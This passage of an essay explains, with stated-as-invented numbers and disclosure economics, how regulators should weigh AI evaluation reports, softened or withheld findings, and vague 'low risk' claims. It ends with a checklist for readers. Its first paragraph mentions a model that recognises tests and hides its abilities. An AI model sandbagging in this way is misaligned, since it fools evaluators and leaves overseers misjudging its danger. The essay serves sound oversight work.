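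Many real cases fall between these two. If both evaluators used the same weak prompts, the second might miss 24 of the 40 dangerous models instead of 8, leaving a risk of about 3%. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could fool both evaluators, even if they worked completely separately.

The developer's control over the text also matters. Suppose it gets 30% of adverse findings softened until they read like clean ones. Of the 200 flagged models, 48 dangerous and 12 safe ones now appear to have clean reports. The risk after a clean report is then

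(40 + 48) / (40 + 48 + 760 + 12) = 88/860, or about 10%.

That is twice the risk after an honest clean report. A second clean report with the same weakness would lower the risk to about 5%, assuming that softening one report made the developer no more or less likely to soften the other. Two reports that the developer could soften would therefore lower the risk about as much as one that it could not.

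The adverse reports that remain after softening are as believable as before. They concern 112 dangerous and 28 safe models, so a model with an adverse report still has an 80% chance of being dangerous. The right to soften reports therefore makes only clean reports less believable. This hurts honest developers too, because a company with a safe model gets much less credit for a clean report if readers know it could have changed the wording.

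Finally, suppose the evaluator tests every model, and developers withhold every adverse report but no clean ones. Readers then see no report on 200 models, 160 of which are dangerous. The lack of a report therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 80%, just as an adverse report would.

| What the regulator learns | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
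| One clean report | 5% |
| One clean report and a repetition of it | 5% |
| Two independent clean reports | About 1% |
| One clean report, when developers soften 30% of adverse findings | About 10% |
| An adverse report | 80% |
| No report, when every model gets a test and developers withhold only adverse reports | 80% |
| No report, when half of all models never get a test | 30% |

The last row depends on how many models are never tested. If the evaluator tests only half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to danger, readers see no report on the 500 untested models, 100 of which are dangerous, or on the 80 dangerous and 20 safe models whose adverse reports are withheld. The risk after silence is then 180/600, or 30%, only slightly above the 20% risk across all models.

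All these numbers are invented, and a recipient will seldom know a real evaluator's error rates. A regulator could estimate those rates by asking evaluators to test a mix of models, some with a deliberately planted dangerous ability and some without it. New evaluators could also build a track record this way without waiting years.

### When silence reveals bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains why a seller's silence can be revealing. A seller might have a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may stay silent or be vague. If the seller stays silent, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should assume exactly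 six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore can't gain from being vague and may as well reveal the number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesperson who can hide any of several pieces of data about a product but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesperson hides is unfavourable, so the salesperson hides nothing. If the same held for AI, a developer with good results would always publish them, and readers would treat a missing result as a bad one.

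Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesperson then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Readers of a system card are often in this position. If a developer ran 20 comparable safety tests and described five, readers should assume the other 15 came out no better than the least reassuring of the five. They can do this only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

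The reasoning fails if buyers can't tell whether the seller is hiding anything. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test sometimes produces no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. Buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an unclear one, so they think somewhat better of a bad product than they should. The regulator who didn't know which models the evaluator had tested was in much the same position. Readers of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* are too, because a company could leave that exercise without anyone announcing it.

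Readers can also infer less from silence when disclosure has drawbacks. Grossman assumes that sellers can reveal the facts, and buyers can then check them, at no cost. But an AI developer may stay silent about a test because the details would help someone build a weapon or because a competitor could use them. Readers then can't assume the worst, but they can ask whether the same reason applies to the missing fact. For example, the danger of publishing virology questions doesn't explain why a developer left out the number of runs.

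*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the argument also requires laws against fraud that are strong enough to keep sellers' disclosures truthful. Laws such as California's SB 53 help only as far as regulators can enforce them.

Buyers must also be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory games reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some players chose whether to reveal information to others. They revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who read safety reports rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer left out, so they may need to be more suspicious of gaps than feels natural.

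### Why "low risk" can cover so much

Grossman and Milgrom deal with facts that someone can verify, such as a number of apples. But a developer can write "We consider the risk low" without effort or expense, and outsiders usually can't prove it false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats such communication as a separate branch of economic theory and traces it largely to Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that an informed sender advising a receiver with somewhat different interests reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication can be more informative when their interests are closer.

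For example, suppose a model's true danger could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the actual value. The regulator wants safeguards exactly as strong as the danger, so a danger of 60 calls for safeguards of 60. The developer always wants them 10 points weaker than the regulator does. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual safeguards and the ones it wants.

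The developer wants safeguards 10 points below the danger, so if the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report 50 when the truth was 60. The regulator would expect this and add 10 points, the developer would report an even lower number, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from exact figures. But the developer can still honestly report "low" for a danger below 70 and "high" for a danger above it. The regulator responds with safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". At a danger of exactly 70, the developer wants safeguards of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers the response to "low" and above 70 the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie.

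The word "low" therefore covers 70% of the scale, even though the two sides disagree by only 10 points. If they disagreed by 2 points, the developer could use up to five different words. If they disagreed by 25 points or more, the regulator would learn nothing from the developer's words.

Real developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, which can make their words more informative than in this example. But the example suggests that a regulator won't get precise statements just by asking for them. It can bring the developer's interests closer to its own, for instance with penalties that grow with the harm, or it can ask for facts that someone can check. (The theory has its own lesson about trusting experts. Kono and Kandori (2021) found that Sobel and Crawford's proof of one of their main theorems contained incorrect statements, although the theorem itself was true.)

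### Questions to put to a report

The questions below start with the report's text and the test it describes, then cover who controlled the report and what evidence exists outside it. They follow this order because it matters little who paid for a test if it was run on the wrong model. If the report leaves a question unanswered, the reader should consider how easily the writer could have answered it. Naming the tested version of a model takes a few words and reveals no dangerous knowledge, so leaving it out deserves more suspicion than withholding a virology question used in the test.

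1. Did the evaluator write this sentence? If a developer or journalist wrote it, the original may contain a range, a condition or a warning that has disappeared.
2. Which version of the model did the evaluator test, and when? The answer can reveal a result from an early checkpoint, or from a model that the developer has since changed.
3. Does the test measure the danger named in the conclusion? A score below the experts' level, for instance, doesn't show that the model can't help a novice.
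4. How hard did the evaluator try to get the model to succeed? A short testing period, a small budget or missing tools can make a capable model look weak.
5. How did the evaluator handle refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test? The choice of rule can change a result many times over, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.
6. What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer say so before the test? Without such a statement, it may have fitted the threshold to the score.
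7. Who could change the text or block it? If the developer could, a reassuring report deserves less confidence, while an adverse one deserves as much as before.
8. What did the developer remove, and does the conclusion depend on it? The answer shows whether readers can judge the main evidence or have to rely on the evaluator's judgement.
9. What did the evaluator accept on the developer's word? This can uncover an untested claim about training, or a set of records that the developer's staff selected and nobody checked for gaps.
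10. How many tests, runs and companies were there at the start? If the report covers fewer, someone may have left out the worst results.
11. Has anyone else checked the result, and could they have found it wrong? Three news sites carrying the same agency story add nothing to each other, and a reviewer who read only the developer's report could not have caught a false score.
12. What probability does the writer attach to the conclusion, and until when does it hold? A writer who answers only "low" may mean almost anything, and one who gives no end date may leave readers relying on a finding about a model that the developer has already replaced.
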